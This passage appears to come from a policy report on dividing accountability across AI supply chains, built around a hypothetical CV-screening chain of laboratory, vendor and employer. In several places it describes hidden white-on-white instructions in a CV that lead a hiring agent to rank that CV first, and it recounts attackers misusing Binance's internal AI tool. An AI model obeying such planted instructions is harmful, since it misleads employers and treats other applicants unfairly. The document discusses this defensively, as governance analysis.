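| Withdraw | The employer knows who depends on the agent | The vendor or the laboratory can end the service | Whoever ends it may not know what will break |

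### Keeping records

The three companies need a shared identifier to match their records of one ranking. The vendor could give each application a random reference number and attach it to every request it sends to the laboratory. This would not make the records anonymous, because the times and details of an agent's activity can still identify a person.

Privacy also limits what the companies can share. Pratt and Tanjaya, whom Rao and colleagues quote, point out that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent. Promises to business customers can block sharing too.

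Summaries avoid some of this difficulty. Anthropic's Clio tool, for example, reports patterns across many conversations. Its developers acknowledge that it involves a trade-off between privacy and detail and cannot establish for certain what a user intended. The laboratory could learn from such a summary that customers use its model to screen CVs, but probably not that one employer is rejecting people with career gaps.

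Someone therefore has to keep full records, and the employer is the natural choice because it already holds the applications. It could restrict access to a few people and delete the records once the deadline for challenging a decision has passed. These records would still miss any recruiter who pastes CVs into a chatbot on a personal account. Several organisations in the workshops would recognise this problem, and one participant complained of not knowing who was using which systems, including on personal devices.

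### Noticing that something has changed

An employer needs a baseline to notice changes in how the agent behaves. Before launch, it could record the share of applicants the agent shortlists, the spread of scores and how often recruiters overrule the ranking. It should also decide how large a change will trigger a review and who will conduct the review. One workshop participant said it was unclear what the plan was after someone detected an anomaly.

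A single employer may have too little data to see a real change. Suppose 50 people with career gaps apply each month and the agent normally shortlists 30% of them, or 15 people. If the rate falls to 26%, the employer shortlists 13, but the monthly number already varies by about three by chance. A vendor with 100 such employers would see the total fall from 1,500 to 1,300, when chance variation is only about 32. The vendor can easily detect the drop if its contracts let it combine the employers' figures.

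Vendors may not build a monitoring service unless customers ask for it. One workshop participant said that without customer demand, nobody will pay for monitoring features.

Even when the figures change clearly, the employer can't tell whether the agent has become worse, because it gets no feedback on rejected applicants. Dolin and colleagues, also quoted by Rao and colleagues, describe the correct answers after release as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Recruiters can partly make up for this by reading a random sample of rejected applications each month without seeing the agent's scores.

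People also change how they use a system. In March, the recruiters might read the top 20 applications in each ranking, and by September only the top five. The agent's output would be the same, but the recruiters would no longer read the application in tenth place. The vendor's figures on scores and rankings would not show this change, so the employer has to check how its recruiters use the rankings.

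### Updates the deployer did not choose

A laboratory can improve a model and still cause problems for those who use it. Suppose the employer rejects everyone who scores below 60, and the vendor's agent moves to a new version of the model. The new version ranks applicants in the same order but scores them four points lower on average. A test of ranking quality would show no difference, but the employer would reject more people even though nobody had changed its settings.

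The vendor therefore has to compare both the scores and the order from the old and new versions, and it needs a way to go back to the old version. The employer should ask for the same chance to compare versions of the agent, because changes to the vendor's instructions can matter as much as a new model.

A customer who stays on an old version may miss a security fix, and the laboratory will eventually stop running the old model. Suppliers may also add new features faster than customers can check them. Rao and colleagues heard from practitioners who struggled to confirm that each new feature complied with their policies before it went live. Keeping new features off by default would give customers time to check them.

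### Hearing from the people affected

Complaints can reveal faults that no statistic covers, but few people complain. Workshop participants expected users to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Dai and colleagues similarly argue that individuals may not report problems because the process is too much trouble or because they don't know it exists.

Applicants who do complain usually write to the employer, which may treat the complaint as one person's dispute. If the same fault affects 40 employers and each receives one complaint, none of them has much reason to suspect a pattern. The vendor would have reason to suspect one if each employer sent it a short description of the complaint with the applicant's name removed. A low number of complaints is weak evidence that the agent is working well, especially when nobody has told applicants where to complain.

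### Why the employer often cannot explain a decision

Piernot and Ana Jankov argue in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (IAPP, November 2026) that the organisation that must explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence it needs. EU law is getting better at settling which organisation has the legal duty, they write, but this does not give that organisation access to the other companies' records.

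Companies that connect an AI service to their own software often log its inputs and outputs. According to Piernot, they often leave out the model version, the prompt, retrieved documents, settings, thresholds and any later processing of the result. This is professional judgement, and no survey in the analysis shows how often it happens. It is consistent with complaints from participants in the NIST workshops about "information asymmetry in monitoring".

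Suppose an applicant asks in November why the employer rejected her in May. The employer has her CV and a score of 41. Since May, the vendor has rewritten the agent's instructions twice and the laboratory has replaced the model. The vendor runs her CV again and gets 58. Without a record of the old configuration, nobody can tell whether the difference comes from the instructions, the model or chance. Any explanation the agent generates now might have nothing to do with the original score.

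Even with good records, engineers can still miss faults that come and go. If a fault occurs on average once in 40 runs, an engineer who repeats the decision 30 times has a 47% chance of never seeing it (0.975³⁰ ≈ 0.47). It takes almost 120 runs to be 95% sure of seeing it. An engineer who closes the case as "could not reproduce" after a few tries therefore has little evidence that the fault is absent.

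The laboratory also lacks evidence. It could check its old model for a bias against career gaps, but the vendor or the employer would first have to describe the fault.

Much of the missing evidence would be easy to keep. The model version, the number of the instruction file, the settings and the cut-off score take up a few lines and contain no personal data, so privacy is a poor reason to omit them. The vendor could store them with every decision and give the employer a copy. Where the record is already lost, the employer should say so and have a person review the application from scratch, which may help the applicant more than a speculative account of the first decision.

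### Fixing the fault or stopping the system

An employer can act before it knows the cause of a problem. It can switch off automatic rejection and keep using the ranking, or stop using the agent and have recruiters read every application. The second option is realistic only if the employer still has enough recruiters who know how to do the work, which it may not if it cut its recruiting team because of the agent.

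Repairing the agent or the model does not help the people the agent has already rejected. The vendor may know which decisions the fault affected, but only the employer has the applicants' details and can offer them another chance. A vendor that reports a fault should include the dates and versions affected, so that the employer can find those applicants.

### Telling other organisations

A flaw found in one product may also affect others built on the same model. Here, a flaw is any condition in a system that leads to undesirable effects or breaks the system's policies. Someone can report a flaw before it hurts anyone, whereas an incident report usually describes something that has already happened.

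*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that flaw reporting for general-purpose AI lags well behind software security. It proposes standard report forms, so that a company can reproduce a flaw and judge how urgent it is. It also calls for developers to run disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs and to protect good-faith researchers from legal action. Its third proposal is shared infrastructure for sending a report to every organisation it may concern. Rao and colleagues quote the paper's criticism of "a lack of a centralized reporting entity".

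That last proposal matters most for a supply chain. If a researcher finds that hidden text in a CV makes the hiring agent rank that CV first, the cause could lie in the agent or the model, and the same trick may work on models from other laboratories. Reporting the flaw to only one vendor could leave others exposed. But sharing it widely also gives more people a method of attack, so a coordinator would have to warn the companies that can fix the flaw before publishing details. Companies may also have to deal with many incorrect reports, and a standard form would reduce that work but not eliminate it.

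Incident databases such as the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the AI Incident Database and MIT's AI Incident Tracker let outsiders study what has gone wrong, but a public entry does not necessarily reach the company that can fix the fault. Each database uses its own criteria. Workshop participants also said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. A fault that slightly disadvantages thousands of applicants may never make the news, because no single applicant can see it.

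The monitor's criteria for including a case can be broad. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026) concerns Coinkite, a Canadian company that used AI tools to check the software in its bitcoin wallets. The tools missed a vulnerability that attackers later exploited. A human reviewer could have missed it too, so a database with stricter criteria might leave the case out. The monitor also includes a success, the OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026), so anyone using the monitor to count harms would need to read the entries first.

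Some laws now require serious incidents to be reported to public authorities, but arrangements between companies are still unsettled, as NIST acknowledged after its May 2026 workshop. In the meantime, a contract can at least specify a contact at each company and how soon each must warn the others.

### Withdrawing a model

A laboratory can withdraw a model it hosts from everyone at once, but not an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. One participant in the NIST workshops called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". The laboratory can publish a warning and remove the official download, but existing copies will keep working. A vendor that built its agent on a renamed, adapted copy may never see the warning.

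Open weights make it easier to explain decisions later, because the vendor can keep the exact model that ranked an applicant and run it again years afterward, whatever the laboratory does. If the laboratory withdraws a hosted model, the vendor can lose its only means of repeating the decision. For a model that could cause severe harm, being able to recall it is more important than being able to rerun it. For an ordinary ranking tool, a vendor could reasonably prefer a copy it controls, provided it accepts the work of tracking warnings about the model.

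### The Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using its internal AI. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. The attack began in June, when an engineer downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. By then, the attackers had learned what the engineer worked on and with whom.

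In September, they approached a second engineer with a fake job offer and, after several interviews, gave the engineer a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October, they used that engineer's computer and the internal AI tool to gain control of systems belonging to two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers. They took 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP within four minutes, then moved on to other cryptocurrencies.

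Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the new element in the hack was the victim's AI, and that no other step needed a model. The case is therefore weak evidence that AI made the theft possible, but better evidence that an internal AI tool needs the same monitoring as an employee with access to important systems.

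Most of the monitoring duties fell to Binance because it deployed the AI tool, controlled the tool's access and was best placed to notice unusual requests during the nine days before the theft. An outside laboratory, if one supplied the underlying model, would probably have seen only requests from a valid Binance account. Binance also had to watch its engineers' computers and the service that authorised transfers.

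The second engineer was the most likely to notice something odd about the job interview, but reporting it would have meant admitting to a job search. Segal did not know whether this delayed anything at Binance. He recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish employees who report such a mistake, which costs almost nothing.

Binance told the public about the theft quickly, but its first account was incomplete. Its *Security Incident Update* of 30 October mentioned one compromised laptop and about $3 billion in frozen funds. Four days later, the company described a five-month campaign and put the frozen or intercepted funds at about $2.85 billion. The early notice was still useful because other companies could help freeze the money before Binance had finished its investigation. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance also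 rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials. However, an alert that someone has to read is too slow for a theft that takes minutes, so the service that authorises transfers needs a limit it can enforce automatically.

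## How responsibility gets lost between organisations

At Binance, one company had most of the monitoring duties. In the hiring chain, the laboratory, the vendor and the employer could each show that they did their job properly, and the agent would still reject a good applicant because of a career gap. Some of the reasons for this existed long before AI.

### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson thought the usual solutions, blaming whoever is in charge or blaming everyone together, both distorted the idea of responsibility.

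Thompson's later chapter *Designing Responsibility* (2017) gives the standard test. People are responsible for an outcome if they helped cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. In a large organisation, many people can plead ignorance or compulsion, or say that someone else would have done the same. The laboratory might say, for example, that the vendor could have bought an equally biased model from a competitor. Thompson replies that if this excuse clears the laboratory, it also clears the competitor, and then nobody is responsible.

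The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in the 1990s. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, lists it as one of her four barriers to accountability, along with treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it.

According to *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023), AI supply chains have made the problem harder. Software companies used to combine standalone components into products they controlled. Now suppliers often run their components as online services and can change them after the sale. The laboratory, the vendor and the employer also have no shared manager to settle disputes over who should fix a fault.

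### Modular work and other people's problems

Software engineers divide large systems into modules so that they can work on one part without knowing the details of the rest. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, studied how this practice affects people's sense of responsibility. They interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but nearly always thought that dealing with that harm was someone else's job.

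They said this at every point in the chain. One person working far upstream compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment, whose customer might use the pipes as gun barrels. An engineer in the middle had built a translation demo from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the software framework he used, and thought the final responsibility lay with the client. Further downstream, a technical lead at a virtual reality company with defence clients was glad that programme managers dealt with the customers, and thought he should not be involved.

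Many interviewees lacked the knowledge or authority to do more. A student building cancer-detection software did not know how the X-ray images had been made, so he could not judge the limits of his data. At one company, engineers filled in the ethics assessments, although a colleague who talked to customers thought he might have more to contribute. A third interviewee knew all his clients but expected to lose track of them once he had 10,000.

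However, some teams found they could reduce harm without controlling what customers did. One removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn a face detector, which finds faces, into a system that identifies people. Another was asked to track garment workers' movements and gave the project such low priority that the client left. Both teams made the harmful use harder, though a determined client could have found another supplier.

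Twenty-seven interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are, and the study predates most of today's AI products, but the findings fit other evidence. The developers in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) wanted to prevent harm but left the main responsibility to users, and many of the IBM developers described earlier saw some risks as another team's job.

### The accountability horizon

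Even a company that wants to take responsibility for the whole chain may not be able to see all of it. It generally knows which companies it deals with directly, and perhaps which companies those deal with, but often nothing further. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the "accountability horizon".

The length of a chain therefore matters. If every company can see only one step in each direction, the vendor in the hiring chain can see both the laboratory and the employer. If a cloud company resells the laboratory's model to the vendor, no company can see both ends. In general, if every company can see only *k* steps each way, no company can see all of a chain with more than 2*k* + 1 members.

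Knowing a company's name also reveals little about what it did. *Position is Power* (2025) gives the example of system prompts, the standing instructions companies give a model before a user types anything. Several companies in a chain can each add a prompt, but each sees only its own. The laboratory might tell its model to be cautious about uncertain claims, and the vendor might tell the agent to score applicants on proven experience. The agent could then mark down foreign qualifications it does not recognise, and neither company would find the reason in its own instructions.

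Cobbe and colleagues conclude that assessing risk is often difficult or impossible, because it requires knowing both how a model was made and how people use it. They suggest that laws based on risk management may be unsuitable for these chains. That goes too far, since the vendor and the laboratory can exchange test cases and warnings without revealing everything they know. But Cobbe and colleagues are right that one company can do a thorough assessment and still miss the main risk.

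Companies also create some of the obstruction. Large suppliers can offer small customers a take-it-or-leave-it contract that disclaims liability and reserves the right to change or withdraw the service, which leaves the customer to answer for the results of technology the supplier controls. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) adds that weak record-keeping makes it hard to find where a failure occurred or which company can fix it, so each company can plausibly blame another.

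### Risks that appear only in combination

Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a business that uses AI may not know about the risks it is supposed to manage. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential. They may not realise that they have created a risk. Or the risk may come from combining several suppliers' technology, in which case it may not appear until someone uses the finished system.

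Better disclosure would deal with the confidential information, but organisations can't disclose risks that nobody has discovered. Suppose the laboratory trains its model to give applicants low scores when it is unsure about them, and to explain why. The vendor leaves out the explanations to keep the ranking easy to read. The employer sees only the scores and automatically rejects everyone below 60. Each choice is defensible by itself, but together they lead to people being rejected because their careers were hard for the model to assess. Somebody has to test the three choices together to discover this.

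A radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 had a similar problem in the 1980s. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes two earlier machines that its Canadian manufacturer, AECL, had developed with a French company. In those machines, the computer merely added convenience to hardware that could work without it. For the Therac-25, AECL reused some of the software but relied on it for safety functions that hardware had performed before. A software fault that safety hardware had kept harmless in an earlier machine could now cause massive overdoses. Years of safe use had shown only that the software was safe with the old hardware.

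Companies may also have reasons not to look for such risks. Reed and colleagues point out that a business produces evidence a regulator can use against it when it monitors its AI closely, but can plausibly claim ignorance if it barely monitors. Penalties for failing to monitor would reduce the advantage of monitoring so little.

Microsoft, a major AI supplier, funded their research. They argue that regulation should also cover suppliers, a conclusion unlikely to please a supplier, but they would leave the main responsibility with the regulated customer. Their analysis of why knowledge stays upstream does not depend on that division of responsibility.

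### Why blame falls on the nearest person

When something goes wrong, the public and the courts often focus on whoever was operating the system. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, and so protects the technology and the people behind it.

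One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water, the reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve stuck open. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators relied on an indirect reading. It wrongly suggested there was too much water, and they turned off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's core melted.

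Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but engineers had designed the control room that misled them, and managers had ignored repeated problems with the filters.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention when the car was driving itself.

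Elish chose well-known accidents to illustrate an idea, so her examples don't show how often operators take unfair blame. The idea is still useful for judging a supply chain. If an employer disciplines a recruiter for approving a bad ranking and closes the case, the vendor never hears about the fault and has no reason to fix it.

### Why half the harm may not pay for a safeguard

A company can also know about a risk, accept that it could act, and still find that acting would cost it more than it saves. Suppose a safeguard would cost the hiring vendor 30 and reduce expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability) by 50. Society would gain 20. But if the vendor bears only half the harm, it would save 25 by spending 30, so it does not buy the safeguard.

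If the vendor were liable for all the harm, the safeguard would save it 50, so it would buy it. If the vendor and the employer each bear half, a contract in which the employer pays towards the safeguard can achieve the same result. The vendor needs at least 5 to cover its loss, and the safeguard is worth 25 to the employer, so any payment between those amounts leaves both better off. With a payment of 15, each gains 10.

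| Who bears the harm | Saving to the companies deciding | Does the vendor buy the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor half, employer half, no contract | 25 | No |
| Vendor all of it | 50 | Yes |
| Vendor half, employer half, with a contract | 50 | Yes |
| Vendor a quarter, employer a quarter, applicants half, with a contract | 25 | No |

The last row is the most realistic for hiring, because rejected applicants are not party to the contract and cannot offer to pay for the safeguard. Even if the vendor and the employer negotiate perfectly, they will buy it only if they together bear more than 60% of the harm (30 ÷ 50).

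Full liability also works less well in practice than in the table. If only half the harm leads to a successful claim, because applicants never learn why the agent rejected them, the vendor would again save 25. Making the vendor pay for all the harm would also give the employer less reason to be careful. The employer might be able to prevent another 20 of harm by spending 5 on checks, but would save nothing by doing so.

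Some lawyers favour strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was not careless, because fault is hard to prove in a long chain. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, mentions such arguments in its review of the paper by Cobbe and colleagues. Under strict liability, applicants would not have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to discover that the agent had harmed them.

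### What aviation, cars and medicines do differently

Aircraft, cars and medicines also pass through many companies, so a long supply chain cannot by itself explain why responsibility gets lost. These industries usually hold one company responsible for the finished product and keep records that link a faulty item to its source.

| Product | Who answers for the whole | How investigators trace a fault |
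|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | The holder of the design approval for the design, and the airline for safe operation | Serial numbers and maintenance records |
| Car | The manufacturer | Vehicle identification number and part records |
| Medicine | The company with permission to sell it | Batch number |
| Hiring agent | Depends on the country and the contracts | Model version and settings, if anyone recorded them |

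A car manufacturer cannot avoid a recall by pointing out that a supplier made the faulty part. When airbags made by the supplier Takata began to explode, car manufacturers recalled about 67 million of them in the United States. They could find the affected cars by vehicle identification number. A vendor that doesn't record which model version ranked which applicant could not find the applicants affected by a faulty version.

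The Takata case is also a warning against idealising these industries. The recalls began years after the first reported explosion, and making one company responsible for the whole car did not stop Takata, a supplier, from giving manufacturers false test data.

These rules do not prevent crumple zones either. Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. She argues that the pilots became a crumple zone for a highly automated aircraft, in an industry with some of the strictest safety rules in the world.

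Safety engineering has still significantly reduced accidents and failures in fields such as aerospace and medical devices, according to evidence cited by Rismani and colleagues. Many safety rules in these fields followed disasters. For example, American regulators changed their reporting requirements for radiation equipment after the Therac-25 accidents.

AI companies could copy the records and the single point of contact fairly easily, but other parts of the system would be harder. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, unlike an aircraft part, which has a known purpose. A laboratory can also update a hosted model overnight, whereas an aircraft part stays the same until someone replaces it. Unfair rankings are also harder to notice than plane crashes, because they look like any other ranking.

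Medicines are the closest comparison, because doctors sometimes prescribe them for unapproved uses and some side effects appear only across many patients. Regulators require drug companies to keep collecting safety reports after a medicine goes on sale. A similar duty for AI vendors would help reveal faults that no single employer can detect.

### Real gaps or unassigned duties

Philosophers disagree about whether this leaves some harms that nobody is responsible for. In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". If neither the manufacturer nor the operator could predict or control what a machine did, it seems unfair to blame either of them, and there may be nobody else to blame.

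*No One to Blame* (2026) identifies nine kinds of condition that it argues make AI accountability impossible. They include responsibility spread across supply chains, systems that people cannot understand, and harms that nobody can trace to a cause.

The opposing view is that most apparent gaps in responsibility are duties that nobody has assigned. *What's my role?* (2024) proposes a way to model who is responsible for what in safety-critical AI, so that organisations can settle this during development. Thompson would also reject many pleas of ignorance. To be responsible, a manager need only have foreseen that mistakes of that kind were likely, not the exact mistake. On this view, not knowing about a particular bias excuses the laboratory and the vendor only if they had taken reasonable care to look for such biases.

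Some of the disagreement is about what "responsibility" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that moral responsibility has several meanings and overlaps with accountability and liability. Organisations can have duties even when nobody is to blame. For example, if the hiring agent fails in a way that nobody could reasonably have expected, it may be wrong to blame anyone, but the employer can still have a duty to reconsider the applicant and the vendor a duty to fix the agent.

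Gaps in blame probably exist. Thompson himself accepts that an organisation can do more harm than its members can fairly be blamed for. But such gaps should be rarer than companies might like to claim, because once people know about a kind of failure, they can foresee it. Many harms are also untraceable because people chose not to keep records.

The Dutch data protection regulator has rejected one attempt to use such a gap as a defence. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated system that flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The regulator replied that whoever deploys a decision-making system and uses its output is responsible for it.

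That approach settles who must answer after a harm. To prevent further harm, Thompson suggests appointing people in advance to look for faults in how an organisation works and get them corrected. These people need enough independence to criticise the organisation and enough inside knowledge to know where to look, which can be hard to combine. If they fail to do the job, they can be held responsible even when many others contributed to the harm.

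## Deciding who should carry which duty

Thompson's suggestion of appointing people in advance to look for faults is easiest to follow inside one organisation. In a supply chain, somebody first has to decide which company should look for which fault. The duty could go to the company that controls the risk, knows about it, profits from it, or can prevent it most cheaply, but these are often different companies.

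### Four principles applied to two risks

One risk in the hiring chain comes from upstream, because the laboratory's model sometimes obeys instructions hidden in a CV, such as white text on a white background. Another comes from use, because the employer rejects the bottom half of the ranking without anyone reading the applications.

Only the laboratory can train the model to resist hidden instructions, but the vendor controls what the model reads and could remove invisible text first. If duties follow control, both companies have a duty. The employer controls the unread rejections because it chose the setting that allows them, although the vendor offered that setting.

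The laboratory knows how often its model obeyed hidden instructions in tests. The vendor knows that the agent reads documents from strangers who have a reason to cheat, which the laboratory may not know. Only the employer is sure to know that nobody reads the rejected applications. A duty based on knowledge should cover whatever a company could have found out with reasonable effort, so that it doesn't reward ignorance.

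Profit is a poor guide to who should act, because all three companies make or save money from the agent, and so do the vendor's investors, who cannot fix anything. Profit is more useful for deciding who should help pay for a safeguard.

The idea that liability should fall on the party that can reduce expected harm at the lowest cost comes from the economics of accident law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises Steven Shavell's 1987 analysis in these terms. If several parties can each reduce the harm, exempting one from liability gives it a reason to do too little.

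Suppose the laboratory could fix the weakness for $400,000, and each vendor could build an equally good filter for $10,000. Fixing the weakness at the laboratory costs less in total if more than 40 vendors need the filter. The laboratory may be the only company that knows how many customers it has, and even it may not know how many of them process documents from strangers.

The vendor could stop applications from being rejected unread by removing the setting. That would take an afternoon, which is far less work than having recruiters at 100 employers read every application. But some employers may use the setting sensibly, for example to turn down applicants who lack a licence that the job legally requires, and they would lose time if the vendor removed it.

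| Principle | Hidden instructions in a CV | Unread rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Laboratory (the model) and vendor (what the model reads) | Employer (the setting) and vendor (offering it) |
| Knowledge | Laboratory (the weakness) and vendor (the exposure to strangers) | Employer |
| Profit | All three companies | Employer and vendor |
| Cheapest prevention | Laboratory if many vendors are exposed, otherwise the vendors | Possibly the vendor |

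Much of this disagreement goes away if a risk can have more than one owner. It makes sense for those who know about a risk to warn others, those who control the system to fix or stop it, and those who profit from it to share the cost. If several companies could build the same safeguard, the one that can build it at the lowest cost can do so. For hidden instructions, the laboratory would test each version of the model and report how often it followed them, and the vendor would remove invisible text.

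The duty to prevent unread rejections is harder to assign. The vendor may be able to prevent them at the lowest cost, but the setting that allows them helps it sell the agent, and the applicants who would benefit from removing that setting are not its customers. The vendor is therefore unlikely to take on the duty unless someone imposes it.

### Combining the principles

The four criteria from Reed and colleagues (contribution to the risk, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm) leave out profit. By these criteria, the employer is clearly responsible for the unread rejections, because it scores highly on all four. For hidden instructions, the criteria divide responsibility between the laboratory and the vendor, but they are unweighted, so they don't determine how much each should do.

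Keeping the regulated business primarily responsible, as Reed and colleagues also suggest, at least gives an applicant or a regulator one organisation to approach. But it would make a small employer responsible for a weakness in a laboratory's model. Reed and colleagues point to a partial remedy from British finance, where the regulator requires firms to secure disclosure, cooperation and access from the companies they outsource to. Suppliers responded by offering terms designed for financial customers. They may resist similar terms for agents, because it is hard to promise anything about an agent's unexpected actions.

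*Governing AI Agents* (2025) also bases liability on the ability to prevent harm, but adds a second criterion, the resources to remedy it. It recommends these criteria over culpability because a culpability standard could let companies excuse themselves by pointing to an agent's autonomy. Resources are a reasonable basis for deciding who should compensate victims but a weak one for deciding who should prevent harm, since the richest company involved may have no way of noticing the fault.

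The division of duties also has to change when someone alters the system. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that if a downstream company strips the safeguards from a model, the developer's liability should fall and the deployer's or user's should rise. It also suggests borrowing from American rules for cleaning up polluted sites by making each contributor liable for its share unless it can show otherwise. That would give every company a reason to keep the records that are often missing.

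### What 272 experts thought

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries who should address 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer a survey over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed them all. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

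The experts rated seven kinds of organisation or person from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose models had a median of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies on most. Affected people scored 2 or 3 on most risks. Users scored at most 3 in the study's results, but its discussion describes their responsibility as moderate to high on many risks.

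The vulnerability ratings were nearly the reverse. Users and affected people scored 4 or 5 on almost every risk, while model developers usually scored 3 or 4. One expert wrote, "I cannot overstate how much more responsible the 'upstream' actors are". Another thought that giving duties to affected people would misplace accountability, because they lack the power to reduce the risk.

The experts thought model developers and governments should lead, but they also expected a great deal from deployers, so an employer could not use these results to excuse itself. Deployers' average rating was 4.3 for discrimination and ranged from 3.7 to 4.7 across the 23 risks for which the team's later company study reports it.

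The study's main weakness for dividing up duties is that it asked for a single rating of responsibility, which it defined as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence. The principles differ on these three things. A 5 for the laboratory could mean that it ought to act, that it is able to, or that it caused the problem. Saeri and colleagues also note that disagreement about responsibility is largely a matter of values, so more data would not resolve it.

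The panelists were specialists in AI risk, 79% of them from Europe or North America, and they were not asked which mitigations work. Their ratings are informed opinion about who should act, so they are not evidence that putting those parties in charge reduces risk.

If companies share responsibility, one could catch what another misses. But Saeri and colleagues warn that the two groups with the highest ratings could fail together. Competition puts a model developer at a disadvantage if it slows down for safety, and gives it a reason to press governments for weaker rules.

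### What large companies acknowledge

In their companion study, Saeri and colleagues checked whether companies publicly acknowledge the same 24 risks. They collected 539 annual reports and other documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. A language model identified passages that mentioned a risk, and people checked the results.

Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 62% acknowledged none, with a 95% confidence interval from 54% to 70%. Companies acknowledged a risk somewhat more often if experts judged their sector vulnerable to it, but not if experts judged them more responsible for it. The table shows some results for the 96 deployers among the 100 largest companies.

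| Risk | Deployers' average responsibility (of 5) | Deployers that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from AI systems interacting | 4.7 | 1% |
| Environmental harm | 4.6 | 15% |
| Discrimination | 4.3 | 43% |
| Worse performance for some groups | 4.3 | 4% |
| Fraud and scams | 4.1 | 28% |
| Concentration of power | 3.7 | 0% |

Of the 13 companies that develop general-purpose models, 11 acknowledged discrimination as a risk but only two acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its designers' or users' goals. Discrimination is a familiar legal risk for any large company, which may explain part of the difference.

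Public documents are a weak guide to what companies do. A company can manage a risk without mentioning it, perhaps to avoid criticism or protect a competitive advantage, or mention a risk without acting on it. The researchers may also have missed documents. They emailed 173 companies to ask for corrections, but only 16 replied. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 described some mitigation, but they rarely linked it to a particular risk, so outsiders could not judge whether it was adequate.

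The sample also leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek because it includes only publicly traded companies. The results for model developers therefore cover companies such as Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, but not several of the laboratories whose duties matter most.

Even so, silence on this scale is a problem for any division of duties that relies on companies to recognise their own. Saeri and colleagues propose that every large company report on a short common list of risks, plus the risks its sector is vulnerable to and those its role makes it responsible for. A bank that deploys agents, for example, would report on AI-enabled cyberattacks, on fraud, and on harm from interactions between agents.

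Some evidence suggests that reporting can change behaviour. A 2021 study found that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government made them report emissions. But emissions are much easier to measure than unfair rankings, and a company can report an AI risk in a sentence without committing to do anything about it.

### The case for placing duties upstream

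A laboratory can fix a fault once for every product built on its model. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data, which is more reliable when done in the model itself than through a separate safeguard for each agent. The laboratory also usually has more technical skill than its customers. For some severe risks, such as a model helping people develop weapons, a safeguard added by one deployer would do little to prevent misuse by people who use the model elsewhere.

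Rules aimed only at the organisation using the AI also don't require suppliers to share what they know. Reed and colleagues point out that an employer could ask for this information in its contract, but only if it knows what to ask for. For example, an employer that has never heard of hidden instructions will not ask how well the model resists them.

However, upstream duties can have unwanted effects. Ramakrishnan argues in the Yale Journal on Regulation that the threat of being sued can discourage frontier developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. This could be a serious loss because society relies heavily on those developers to discover such risks. One answer is to require testing and disclosure directly, so that a laboratory cannot protect itself by remaining ignorant.

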